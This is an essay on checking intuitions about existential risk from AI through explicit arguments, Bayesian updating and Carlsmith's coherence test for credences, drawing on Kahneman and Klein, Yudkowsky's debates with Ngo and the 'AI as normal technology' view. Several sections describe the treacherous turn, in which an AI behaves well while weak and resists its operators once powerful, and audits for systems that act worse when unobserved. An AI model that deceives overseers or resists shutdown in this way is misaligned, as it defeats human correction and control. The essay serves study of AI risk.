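# Testing Intuitions About AI Risk with Explicit Arguments and Scored Predictions

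## What it means to check an intuition about AI risk

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether advanced systems could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Many of them had an intuition about the answer before they heard any arguments, and kept it afterwards. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) describes months of conversations in which people changed their minds about small things but hardly ever about big ones. He thought that people who began with a strong sense that the risk was very small, or that it was considerable, were likely to change their minds only if their friends did. Checking an intuition like this means finding out how much to trust it by some means other than asking people how strongly they feel it.

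Two of these feelings are common. People who are alarmed about AI feel that a system that behaves well while it is weak will stop doing so once it is powerful. Sceptics feel that the world changes slowly, so societies will absorb AI as they absorbed other technologies.

The best-known form of the alarmed intuition is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own values once nobody can stop it. *Treacherous Turn*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum (a website for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend), explains the reasoning. A weak agent gains from trading with others and from looking friendly to operators who could shut it down or change its goals. Once it can take what it wants and resist its operators, it no longer has those reasons to behave well.

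One can share the alarm without imagining any pretence, though. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers have to align an AI (give it aims that humans can live with) before it is capable of killing them, that the alignment has to hold afterwards, and that they never get to test it thoroughly in the conditions that matter. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* imagines developers who do honest work on one model and fix its problems, then scale up and see their methods fail on the next model. A little tinkering would have fixed those methods, but unlike early steam engineers, these developers can't tinker after a failure.

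The sceptical intuition has careful defenders too. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025 and restated its thesis that September. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe a long chain of causes between a new AI capability and its effects on society. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn them, and organisations and laws have to adjust. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Prospect magazine gives radiology as an example. Nine years before its article, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. Since then, the Mayo Clinic has deployed more than 250 AI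 models, mostly in radiology, and increased its number of radiologists by 55%.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have gradual effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. They complained when readers who were disappointed by one new model, GPT-5, adopted their view. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model does not refute that view.

Both feelings can contain more than one claim. "It will turn on us" could mean that the system was pretending, or that the training failed to carry over, and different evidence bears on each. "We will absorb it" also contains two claims, as its own defenders have pointed out. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say that slow adoption limits what AI does to jobs, but that an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to reform itself. Their optimism about misuse therefore rests on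 a separate argument, about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability and how well society can prepare. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) accepted their account of jobs but rejected their account of danger, a distinction that someone who has only the feeling may never notice.

The argument for catastrophic AI risk is short. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the leading AI companies openly aim to build systems that can do anything a human can. Suppose they succeed, and the systems pursue goals on their own. Suppose also that nobody works out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and that they are competent enough to get their way. Then AI systems will steer the future against human interests, and the result could be an existential catastrophe,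 meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. The research group AI Impacts lists a version of this argument first among ten. Some of the others don't require AI to disobey people; for example, AI might speed up the invention of terrible weapons. AI Impacts also lists objections, including that AI may not tend towards harmful goals, that greater competence may not beat every other form of power, and that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which have not caused such a catastrophe. People who accept the argument differ widely in how confident they are. According to *IABIED Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) in the near future. Nielsen thinks the risk is large enough to take very seriously but refuses to put a number on it.

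### Intuitions, arguments and credences

An *intuition* is a judgement that a person makes without being able to state the steps that led to it. Jan Kulveit (2022), in *Limits to Legibility*, illustrates this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One part of AlphaGo searches through possible continuations, and anyone can read the resulting lines of moves. The other part is a neural network that evaluates a position and outputs something like a feeling for how promising it is. That feeling condenses a huge number of past games and is very hard to trace back to particular ones. Kulveit thinks human reasoning also mixes explicit search with feelings of this kind.

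An intuition differs from an emotion such as fear, which is neither true nor false, although the two often arrive together. A nervous passenger can dread the flight and still judge that the plane will land, and a person can calmly expect disaster from AI. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, has written about his gut lagging behind conclusions that his head had already accepted. *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap* attributes this gap to failing to picture the future in enough detail. An intuition is also harder to give up than a guess. Someone with no view on when AI will outperform doctors will name a year if asked, then swap it for another without any sense of loss. A considered judgement is one that a person still holds after looking at the reasons for it and the best objections to it. Its content may be exactly the same as that of the intuition it grew from, but the person has now examined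 it.

An *explicit model* is a stated set of claims and reasons meant to lead to a conclusion. It is a *legible argument* if its premises, inferences and sources are clear enough for a stranger to check each one. *Epistemic Legibility* (Van Nostrand, 2022) took the word "legible" from the political scientist James C. Scott and applied it to reasoning. Its example is a figure for England's GDP in 1700, given to the last digit, with tax records and a method cited in support. Van Nostrand made the number up, so it is surely wrong, but a reader could find that out. The claim "Historically, England was rich" gives a reader nothing to check. An illegible claim may well be right, however.

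A *credence* is the probability a person gives a claim. A *crux* is a claim that would change a person's view of the larger question if they learned whether it was true. Whether AI systems will soon improve themselves without human help is a crux for the writer Scott Alexander, a co-author of the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is not a crux for them, because they think the main obstacles lie outside the technology. An *advance prediction* is a claim about what someone will observe, put on record before they observe it.

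Narayanan and Kapoor also checked one of their own intuitions. AI adoption feels like a tsunami to them, as it does to everyone else, but they think the figures show nothing of the kind. They first attributed the feeling to bias, then changed their minds after asking what might be causing it. In the 1990s, high prices and slow connections spread people's decisions to use the internet over years. Now a new AI capability reaches everyone at once, and each person has to keep deciding whether to use it. On this account, people correctly sense how fast these choices arrive but mistake it for how fast people change the way they work. Explaining the feeling this way is better than simply trusting or dismissing it, and the explanation is plausible, but it suits their thesis and they offer no measurements to support it.

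### Bayes' rule in odds form

A person with a credence needs to know how far a new observation should move it. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

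As an example with invented numbers, someone with the alarmed intuition might give a 20% probability to the claim that a certain line of AI systems will turn harmful once it is powerful. Auditors examine a current, weak system for signs that it behaves worse when it seems to be unobserved. The person thinks the audit has a 30% chance of finding such signs if the claim is true, and a 10% chance (mostly false alarms) if it is false. If the auditors find signs, the likelihood ratio is 30/10, or 3, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4 and the credence rises from 20% to about 43%. If they find none, the ratio is 70/90, or about 0.78, and the credence falls to about 16%.

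The clean result changes the credence so little because it was likely whether or not the system was dangerous. If the person believes that a dangerous system would hide its intentions so well that the audit would flag it no more often than a harmless one, both ratios become 1 and the audit cannot change the person's credence at all. The alarmed intuition is awkward to test because people who hold it and people who reject it both expect weak systems to behave well.

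Odds also make it easier to compare people who start from different places. A likelihood ratio of 2 moves someone from 50% to 67%, but moves someone at 99% only to about 99.5%. One reader of the AI Impacts list wanted to rate its arguments in odds for roughly this reason. A reply warned that the ten likelihood ratios would not be independent. Several of the arguments describe the same path to the same disaster in different words, so multiplying the ratios would count one consideration many times. A more basic limit is that the rule cannot supply the 20%, the 30% or the 10%. Where nobody has data, those numbers are intuitions too, though smaller ones that are easier to argue about.

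### Why waiting will not settle the matter

People usually check an intuition by waiting to see who was right. In *Limits to Legibility*, Kulveit compares a newcomer to the AI debate to a Go novice watching two grandmasters disagree about a position. A reader replied that grandmasters have won and lost many games. Those results let an outsider verify their expertise, and playing the games trained their intuition in the first place. Nobody has a comparable record with catastrophes caused by AI, because none has happened. The first may be decades away, and if it came, it might leave nobody to check who was right.

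Humanity's survival would not settle whether fears about AI were justified, because, as Nielsen notes, a sufficiently strong argument for an existential risk will probably lead people to act and so avert it. He grew up worrying about the hole in the ozone layer, which an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, largely dealt with. Many people at the time also feared runaway population growth, which birth control, urbanisation and better food production have mostly defused. The fact that these disasters never came does not show whether the warnings were false alarms or whether people heeded them. Nielsen took comfort from such cases for decades and expected worries about AI to fade in the same way, but by 2023 he thought the problem was getting rapidly worse.

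Waiting is also a poor test of the sceptical intuition. When the *AI 2027* team asks Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 will look like, they say it will look pretty much like 2025. They decline to offer a scenario for 2035 or 2045 because they think such forecasting only makes sense within the rival view. They also doubt that anyone will be able to say, even in hindsight, whether "artificial general intelligence" (roughly, AI as broadly capable as a person) has arrived. The two camps already disagree about how fast people are adopting AI, and each is growing surer of its own account. Ten years without a catastrophe would count against someone who had predicted one within five years, but barely against someone who had named no date, and they would not show the sceptic that the eleventh year was safe.

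### The order of the checks

The reader who objected to the Go comparison said that gut intuitions can still be tested by turning them into arguments that others can check fairly easily, and by making predictions that someone can assess objectively. Both methods need some preparation, and the reader conceded that both are hard.

A sensible first step in checking an intuition about AI risk is to ask whether the person's experience could have taught them anything about the matter. If it could, the feeling is some evidence even before anyone explains it. The next step is to write the intuition out as premises, which lets a critic accept some and reject others. With the alarmed intuition, for example, a critic can accept that weak systems have reasons to behave well and still deny that powerful ones will have goals worth betraying anyone for. But people can produce tidy reasons that had nothing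 to do with why they believed something, and that possibility needs examining before anyone treats a refuted argument as a refuted intuition.

Once both arguments are written down, the people who disagree can look for their cruxes, some of which concern things that will be observable within a few years. Those who suspect that AI will turn on us must then restate that intuition as a question with a date and a rule for deciding the answer, so that their forecast can turn out wrong. Some of them object that a theory about an eventual catastrophe need not predict anything sooner, and the value of the exercise depends partly on whether they are right. The next steps are to examine the records of people who made scored forecasts and to consider what an outsider should believe when, according to AI Impacts, even the typical estimates of different expert groups range from 0.4% to 5%. The sceptical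 intuition that societies will absorb AI has to go through the same steps, with its own premises and date.

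## When a gut feeling counts as evidence

A fire commander who suddenly feels that a floor is about to give way should get the crew out before working out why. A stock trader can feel just as sure that a share is about to rise, but that feeling is almost no evidence that it will. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein try to explain the difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). The two psychologists expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong, while Klein had studied professionals whose intuitions were very good. They found that they agreed on most of the substance and that their sharpest differences were emotional.

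### How experience trains an intuition

Kahneman and Klein adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a kind of recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a memory, and the memory contains the answer. Chess masters can find a good move quickly because they recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. Klein found something similar in fire commanders, who usually thought of only one option, imagined carrying it out, and altered it if they saw a problem. He had expected them to compare two options.

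This kind of recognition depends on two conditions. The environment has to contain valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable connection to what happens next, and the person needs a chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions. A burning building very probably shows signs of weakness before it collapses, and a commander sees many fires and soon learns how each one ends. Picking shares doesn't meet the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a rise, buyers would already have pushed the price up. Cues can be valid and still leave some uncertainty. Good poker players lose plenty of hands, but their skill makes them money over many hands.

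Long-range political forecasting does badly on both predictability and feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that highly educated and experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. They attribute this to the task rather than to the experts. In their example, the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how. Forecasters also have little to learn from, because feedback on their long-range judgements comes late and rarely, and leaves room for excuses.

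The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where practice teaches the wrong lesson "wicked". One of his examples is an early-twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease he was predicting. He had plenty of practice and feedback, but each new case made him more confident in his hunches.

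People can't tell by introspection whether an intuition is reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he continued to feel just as sure. He and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that anyone judging an intuition should look at the environment and the person's history of learning in it. An intuition that fails this check may still be right, but other people have no reason to rely on it.

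### Applying the conditions to AI

Whether someone has a trained intuition about AI risk depends on the claim. Kahneman and Klein describe professional skill as "fractionated", meaning that the same person can be expert at one task and poor at a closely related one. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. AI researchers find out fairly quickly whether a change to a training run improved the model, so after some years their hunches about such changes deserve some trust. Predicting whether a system far more capable than any human would turn on its makers is a different task, and no researcher has ever seen the result of such a prediction. The same limit applies to sceptics. A manager who has introduced software at ten hospitals may have a well-trained sense of how slowly hospitals change, which is evidence about the eleventh hospital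 but much weaker evidence about what an attacker, who doesn't need hospitals to adopt AI, could do with it.

People can easily fail to notice when they apply an intuition outside the field where they developed it. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* makes this complaint about the "security mindset" that some alignment researchers recommend, arguing that it assumes intuitions from computer security are good predictors of how hard or valuable different lines of alignment research will be. Engineers can reasonably train their intuitions in computer security, since attackers break real systems often enough for them to learn from it. But they can't learn from defending computer networks whether neural networks fail in the same ways.

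Intuitions about AI catastrophe may meet the first condition even though the outcome, much like the events in Tetlock's study, depends on companies, governments and accidents. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next January, but anyone in Norway can say that January will be colder than July. Similarly, if some simple regularity connects very capable AI with a loss of human control, the political details may not matter much. People with the alarmed intuition think they have seen such a regularity, while sceptics think they have seen a different one, that societies take up new technology slowly. Each regularity may hold in the cases seen so far, but the two sides disagree about whether it extends to systems that nobody has built yet. Neither side can assume that it does when claiming that its intuition is trained.

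The second condition is harder to meet. People have never seen an AI catastrophe or a superhuman system that did no harm, so they can't learn from either outcome. The feedback they do get, from weaker systems, may be misleading. If weak systems behave well for reasons that disappear once they are strong, each year without a catastrophe reassures sceptics but gives them no evidence about the danger. Alarmed people can make a similar mistake when they treat an impressive new model as confirmation. Many sceptics also expected models to improve, and a better model is stronger evidence about how soon powerful systems will arrive than about what goals those systems will have.

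The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer defines intuition more strictly. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* reports that his definition requires long experience, so most feelings about AI catastrophe would not qualify. Experts might also be especially quick to distrust such a feeling. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* finds that elite experts stand out partly for knowing when they can rely on intuition and when they need to deliberate. Kahneman and Klein likewise describe recognizing an unfamiliar situation as a mark of expertise, and superhuman AI is an extremely unfamiliar situation.

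### Yudkowsky's claim to a trained intuition

In 2021, MIRI organised a series of written conversations in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers tried to find out why they disagreed about the difficulty of alignment. The second was about how AI systems gain capabilities. In it, Yudkowsky told Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, that much of what he knows comes from working with deep generalisations. These are simple patterns that apply to cases where the fit isn't obvious at first. He said he had learned to extend them to new cases correctly, and that he had this knowledge before he tried to argue for it. He thought most people he talks to have no experience of doing this and confuse it with empty generalising, such as blaming capitalism for everything. Trying to convey the real source of his knowledge therefore "feels doomed" to him.

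One of Yudkowsky's patterns is expected utility, the rule of giving each possible outcome a value, weighting that value by the outcome's probability, and picking the action with the highest total. When Ngo asked about the concept, Yudkowsky answered that to understand it as he does, Ngo would need to do homework exercises that Yudkowsky didn't know how to prescribe. One set might be to take people whose choices supposedly can't fit the rule and work out how to extract money from them, a few dozen times over. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap to a drink they prefer. A trader can repeat this cycle of swaps until they run out of pennies. Anyone can follow one such case, but Yudkowsky thinks that doing dozens changes what a person notices, so that they recognise planning towards outcomes where other people don't.

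This affects which AI abilities Yudkowsky expects to come together. In the first conversation, he and Ngo discussed whether an AI could become superb at proving theorems without acquiring goals in the real world. Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. He told Ngo that people who don't know what theorem-proving has in common with manipulating humans will think the two are easier to separate than they are, and that Ngo could correct for this bias even without knowing the details. Ngo replied that ignorance also produces the opposite bias, since people who don't know how various abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be much too ready to assume that anything able to see could also hear. So ignorance alone doesn't favour either of them, and the argument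 depends on Yudkowsky having the knowledge that he says Ngo lacks.

Kahneman and Klein would not hold it against Yudkowsky that he can't fully explain his intuitions, since skilled people often can't name the cues they use. The money exercises seem to be good training for recognising incoherent choices, because the rules are exact and each attempt either extracts the money or fails. They don't train a person to predict what people will get by training neural networks on ever more data, and Yudkowsky's feedback on that has been slow and mixed. In his old debates with the economist Robin Hanson, he had argued that general abilities would not need a separate design for each field. GPT-3 later generalised more widely, with a simpler design, than even he had argued. He also told Ngo that he had concentrated on AI systems that improve themselves and missed the duller possibility that companies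 would get powerful systems by using far more computing power in training. He thought he could have foreseen this. Two lessons of this size in more than a decade are far less feedback than a chess player gets in ten thousand hours of practice. Ngo wanted to see successful advance predictions before he trusted the theory that far, and Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong thing to demand.

Other people with years of practice have different impressions. In the last conversation of the series, Yudkowsky said that optimists keep their descriptions abstract because any concrete plan would be much more obviously wrong. Rohin Shah, a more optimistic alignment researcher, said he had exactly the same experience with stories about doom. To him, they seemed vague about how people come to build a superintelligence that is misaligned enough to cause extinction. They could both be right that the other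 side's stories lack detail. But if each treats the missing detail as a sign that the story is false, at least one of them is wrong, and we can't tell which from the strength of their impressions.

### Asking where the intuition came from

Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky might have good intuitions. In a written exchange with Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, he said that in almost every field people make progress by working on many concrete problems until they develop good intuitions about them. Alignment is hard to learn this way because researchers get no signal that they are going in the right direction. So if Yudkowsky's intuitions about why proposed solutions fail are correct, his verdicts on particular proposals are valuable to everyone else as a kind of training data. Ngo wanted more of those verdicts and less general discussion of how to think. He pointed out that philosophy of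 science has done very little to improve science, and he thought that Yudkowsky's long writings on rationality had not much improved how readers reason about particular questions.

Shimi wanted Yudkowsky to explain how he had formed his intuitions. Unlike an outside philosopher laying down principles for a field they had never worked in, Yudkowsky had done the concrete work and thought about his own method. If he described that method, others could analyze it as a way of finding the truth, and might then be able to say why his comparisons between AI and other things deserve more trust than an ordinary bad analogy. Shimi also thought that working scientists had a good record of thinking about method for practical reasons, at least until the early twentieth century.

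Something close to Shimi's proposal has worked in a hospital. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they did it. Researchers discussed specific incidents with them in detail and identified a range of cues, including some not yet in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers used the cues to create a training programme for new staff.

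An interviewer could try this with Yudkowsky, going back through proposals he has rejected and asking what he noticed first. It might suit Ngo too, since the interview would start from verdicts on concrete cases. But blood tests had shown that the nurses were often right, even before anybody knew how they did it, and Yudkowsky has no equivalent test. Ngo's point that alignment research gives no signal of being on the right track applies to Yudkowsky too, so the interview could reveal what he pays attention to without revealing whether it predicts anything. It would be more useful for finding faults in his reasoning. If he rejects proposals because they resemble failures in some other field, for example, critics could ask whether the resemblance is deep enough to matter.

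### Why Carlsmith trusts his calm less

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith describes the opposite problem to Yudkowsky's, since he felt less worried than his arguments implied he should be. When he first heard of the risk, in 2013, he laughed and mentioned a film about robots. The arguments later persuaded him to take it seriously, but he couldn't picture it. He once asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute how to imagine an AI killing people, and the answer was "whirling knives". For some years he treated his calm as important evidence, because he thought gut feelings could be more accurate than explicit reasoning. He came to trust it less after thinking about other things that people fully expect but that don't feel real to them.

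Carlsmith gives the example of young men who enlist at the start of a war. They might say that the trenches will be horrible and that some of their friends will die, but with flags and smiling relatives around them, they don't feel it. He quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace, who says that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. He also writes about death, which everyone knows is coming, but which people often seem to discover again when a doctor shows them the scans. A gut feeling that you will never die is hardly evidence of immortality, since it doesn't come from following research on ageing.

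The examples closest to AI come from Carlsmith's own reactions. He had expected language models to improve fast, but he was still shaken when he tried the newest ones. He realised that he had never properly imagined just talking to a clever machine, even though he had talked to Siri. Around the same time, researchers put 25 AI agents in a simulated world similar to the computer game The Sims, where the agents did things like host a Valentine's Day party. Reading about it, Carlsmith felt more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation, even though he had learned almost nothing new. A friend had told him months before that such agents were coming, and he hadn't doubted it.

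If Carlsmith would have felt calm whether or not AI was going to be dangerous, because he couldn't picture the danger, then the likelihood ratio is 1 and his calm should not have changed his credence. His examples make a good case for this, but they don't show that AI is dangerous. He picked cases where the danger was real, and a sceptic could list vivid fears that never came true.

Carlsmith knows that alarm can be just as uninformative. A person with a flying phobia can predict that a crash will seem far more likely once they are on board. They shouldn't raise their estimate in advance, because the fear will come even if the plane is safe. He says that whether to trust one's future fear of AI is a judgement call, and he mostly trusts his, because his future self will have seen a lot more. He also thinks that being close to something helps a person grasp what it means. A journalist may have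 the accurate casualty count, he says, but he trusts the soldier to know what a casualty is. The comparison is slightly awkward for him, because the soldier's knowledge bears on how bad each death is, while an estimate of the chance of catastrophe is more like the journalist's count.

He still thinks a gut feeling can be an important signal. If people say they believe in a danger but don't feel or act as though they do, he thinks they should ask themselves why. He warns that someone who urges others to ignore their gut may be trying to get past a defence those people need. If he meets a very advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he will take that as evidence that he is missing something now.

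### The coherence test

Carlsmith also offers a check for anyone who can put a number on the risk. Suppose a person's present credence in an AI catastrophe is p, and call their credence at some later date P. They don't know P yet, because it depends on evidence they haven't seen. If they trust themselves to respond sensibly to that evidence, then

p = the expected value of P

The expected value is the average of the credences they might end up with, each weighted by its probability. If that average were higher than p, they would already have a reason to be more worried.

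One direction of change can still be much more likely than the other. Suppose someone is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to read the result in the newspaper. There is a 99% chance that their credence will rise to 100% and a 1% chance that it will fall to 0%. They can be very confident that it will rise, but the average is still 0.99 × 100% + 0.01 × 0% = 99%, because the unlikely fall is much larger than the likely rise.

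The rule does restrict how likely a big rise can be. Let q be the chance that the person's credence will reach at least k times its present value. A credence can't go below zero, so even if it falls to zero in every other case, the average is at least q × k × p. That average has to equal p, so q × k can't be more than 1, and therefore

q ≤ 1/k

The limit applies to the chance of *ever* reaching that level, because the person can choose as their later date the first day on which they get there. Here are some cases:

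| Present credence in catastrophe | Later credence | Highest coherent chance of ever getting there |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% or more | 50% |
| 1% | 10% or more | 10% |
| 5% | 10% or more | 50% |
| 0.00002% | 1% or more | 1 in 50,000 |
| 99.99% | 99% or less | 1% |

The figure of 0.00002%, or one in five million, comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. Carlsmith notes that Thorstad has since called it too generous and doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound. The last row applies the rule to the chance that no catastrophe happens, which would have to rise a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1%. People who are nearly certain of catastrophe must therefore also be nearly certain that they will never have much hope of avoiding it.

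The test is most useful against people who are waiting for a signal. A sceptic might put the risk below one in a thousand because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for it. Suppose they admit a 10% chance that such a paper will appear in the next ten years, and that it would raise their estimate above 1%. That possibility alone contributes more than 10% × 1%, or one in a thousand, to the average of their possible future estimates, so their estimate should already be above one in a thousand.

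Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, their credence in doom will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Their credence now should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But from a distance the person may not foresee how they will react. They guess that a scary GPT-6 would only take them to 20%, and arrive at 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. A bookmaker could exploit the mistake. The person agrees that if GPT-6 turns out to be scary, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them by then, so the deal looks good. When the model arrives they value the ticket at $50, and they still have to hand it over for $30. (Somebody would also have to be around to collect.)

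He caught himself making this kind of mistake. In a 2021 report he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply a probability of catastrophe of 5/65, or about 8%, if such AI were developed. But when he imagined facing a machine that surpassed humans in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. Soon afterwards he more than doubled his estimate. In 2021 he should have thought such an increase less than 50% likely.

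### Worry that can rise predictably

People who think a catastrophe is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over time. If they are right, they should see more reassuring evidence, such as a slump in AI progress, better methods for understanding how models work internally, or an absence of deceptive behaviour where others had predicted it. Someone who puts the probability at 5% but expects to be more worried every year has reason to reconsider that estimate.

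There are exceptions, and Carlsmith takes one from Grace. A passenger on a boat heading down a river is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign a mile downstream will say so. If there is, the passenger thinks there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill everyone on board. Their credence in dying is therefore 0.8 × 10% = 8%. After a mile, there is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and their credence will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see the sign and their credence will drop to zero. The average of these outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 8%. So the passenger can expect to become more worried while also expecting to survive, and if the waterfall turns out to be small, the worry will vanish at the end.

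Some sceptical views about AI look like this. In 2021, Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that advanced AI would come into view. As it did, his estimate of the risk could reasonably rise from 5% to about 8%, then fall again if nothing terrible followed. But his estimate more than doubled, and an increase that large needs either surprising evidence or a mistake in the original number.

The waterfall case also depends on what the passenger can hear. If a big waterfall can be heard from a mile away and a small one can't, then silence is evidence against a big one, and the passenger's credence in a big one should start falling well before the edge. Alarmed people who expect AI to look harmless until very late can coherently take little comfort from good behaviour today. But if finding deception would make them more worried, finding none has to make them at least slightly less worried, as in the earlier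 audit example. Carlsmith once overheard a worried researcher say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort, which no coherent set of credences allows.

### Coherent and wrong

The test compares a person's credences only with each other, so it can't show which of two coherent people is closer to the truth. Someone who puts the risk at 0.001% and expects to stay there for life can pass, and so can someone at 95% who expects the same. Even a person who has resolved to ignore all future evidence passes, because their expected future credence equals their present one. The test can still reveal when someone's credence leaves out something they already know.

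Failing the test is not conclusive either. Someone with coherent beliefs who puts the risk at 1% can have up to a 10% chance of later putting it at 10%, so one sceptic's alarm after a new release may just be an unlikely event. A hundred sceptics becoming alarmed in the same month also doesn't prove much, because they all saw the same release and it may really have surprised them. Carlsmith adds that people can lose track of why their view shifted. The evidence may have built up from several directions, for example as more of the world came to agree.

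People can change very small probabilities by huge factors for no particular reason. Carlsmith imagines someone who has to give a probability that the next president will be a potato. They say one in 10^50, then change it to one in 10^40. By the 1/k rule, they should have given at most a one in ten billion chance of ever making such a large increase. But nobody would conclude that they had learned anything or reasoned badly. They had no worked-out set of expectations behind either figure, and the same may be true of some of the tiny probabilities people give for AI risk. Larger estimates can fluctuate too. Some days Carlsmith can't see how AI could go well, and on others the argument for doom strikes him as oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at a time. If she is right, it would be better to test someone's average estimate over many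 days than the one they give on a bad day.

Someone who fails the test also shouldn't try to fix this by sticking to their old estimate. Suppose a person who once gave Thorstad's figure sees the latest systems and now thinks 20% is about right. Their earlier estimate implied at most a one-in-a-million chance of ever moving that far. They may feel they ought to settle for something lower now, even though the earlier figure may simply have been much too low. Carlsmith says that worrying evidence might have arrived soon after his 2021 report and justified raising his estimate from 5%, but he is just as ready to say that the 5% was wrong.

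## Writing an intuition out as an argument others can check

Because Carlsmith had published the steps that led to his 5% estimate, he could say that it was wrong and critics could identify which steps were at fault. Most probabilities of doom reach people without any steps. In September 2026, a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon helped start an online panic. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) described millions of people finding out that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction and get answers of 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Readers who see only a figure like 20% may be frightened or laugh, but they can't check the reasoning behind it for mistakes.

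### What a stranger needs in order to check an argument

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who spot-checks the claims in non-fiction books before spending much time on them, argues in *Epistemic Legibility* that being easy to argue with is a virtue in itself. She thinks the psychologist Carol Dweck's book *Mindset* is very wrong, but credits Dweck with making this so easy to say. Dweck told children that they had done well on a set of problems, then praised some for being smart and others for working hard, and she reported the exact words. So Scott Alexander could object that the whole intervention was a change of three short words, which had supposedly raised the share of children choosing challenging goals from 8% to 67%. If Dweck had written only that she encouraged some children and discouraged others, he would have had much less to object to.

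As Van Nostrand remembers it, health agencies said early in the Covid pandemic that the virus couldn't be airborne because its particles were larger than five microns, but they never said where the five-micron figure came from. A researcher eventually spent dozens of hours or more tracing it and concluded that it probably came from studies of tuberculosis, which has to get deeper into the lungs than most germs do. If the agencies had cited a source, somebody could have caught the problem much sooner.

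In 2017, Luke Muehlhauser set out similar standards, called "reasoning transparency", for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Muehlhauser complains that many scientific papers give little indication of how confident their authors are in each claim, or cite an entire book for a point without giving a page. Van Nostrand recommends replacing words like "probably" with numbers, even if the range is enormous, and has seen very long arguments end suddenly once both sides gave figures. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the list used by reviewers of Carlsmith's report, asks for rough probabilities because even those are better than "plausible" or "significant risk".

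An author also has to keep the premises separate and define the important words. Van Nostrand expected James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, a book about the earliest states, to be the easiest check she had ever done, because he labelled his claims and sources so well. But when she checked his date for the first walled state, she found a walled city 3,000 years older. She couldn't tell whether it counted as a state, because Scott doesn't explain what makes a city a state in his first three chapters. Leaving "catastrophe" or "aligned" undefined can cause the same problem in arguments about AI.

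Van Nostrand accepts "gut feeling" as a source, as long as the author labels it. She used to search online for her own beliefs and link to the first article that agreed with her. She regrets this because discrediting the article wouldn't necessarily have changed her mind. She suggests a similar test for the points an author offers in support of a claim. If a critic disproves a point, it was evidence if the author would reconsider the claim, and only an illustration if the author would reply that there are a million other cases. When authors label their points this way, critics can see what would change their minds.

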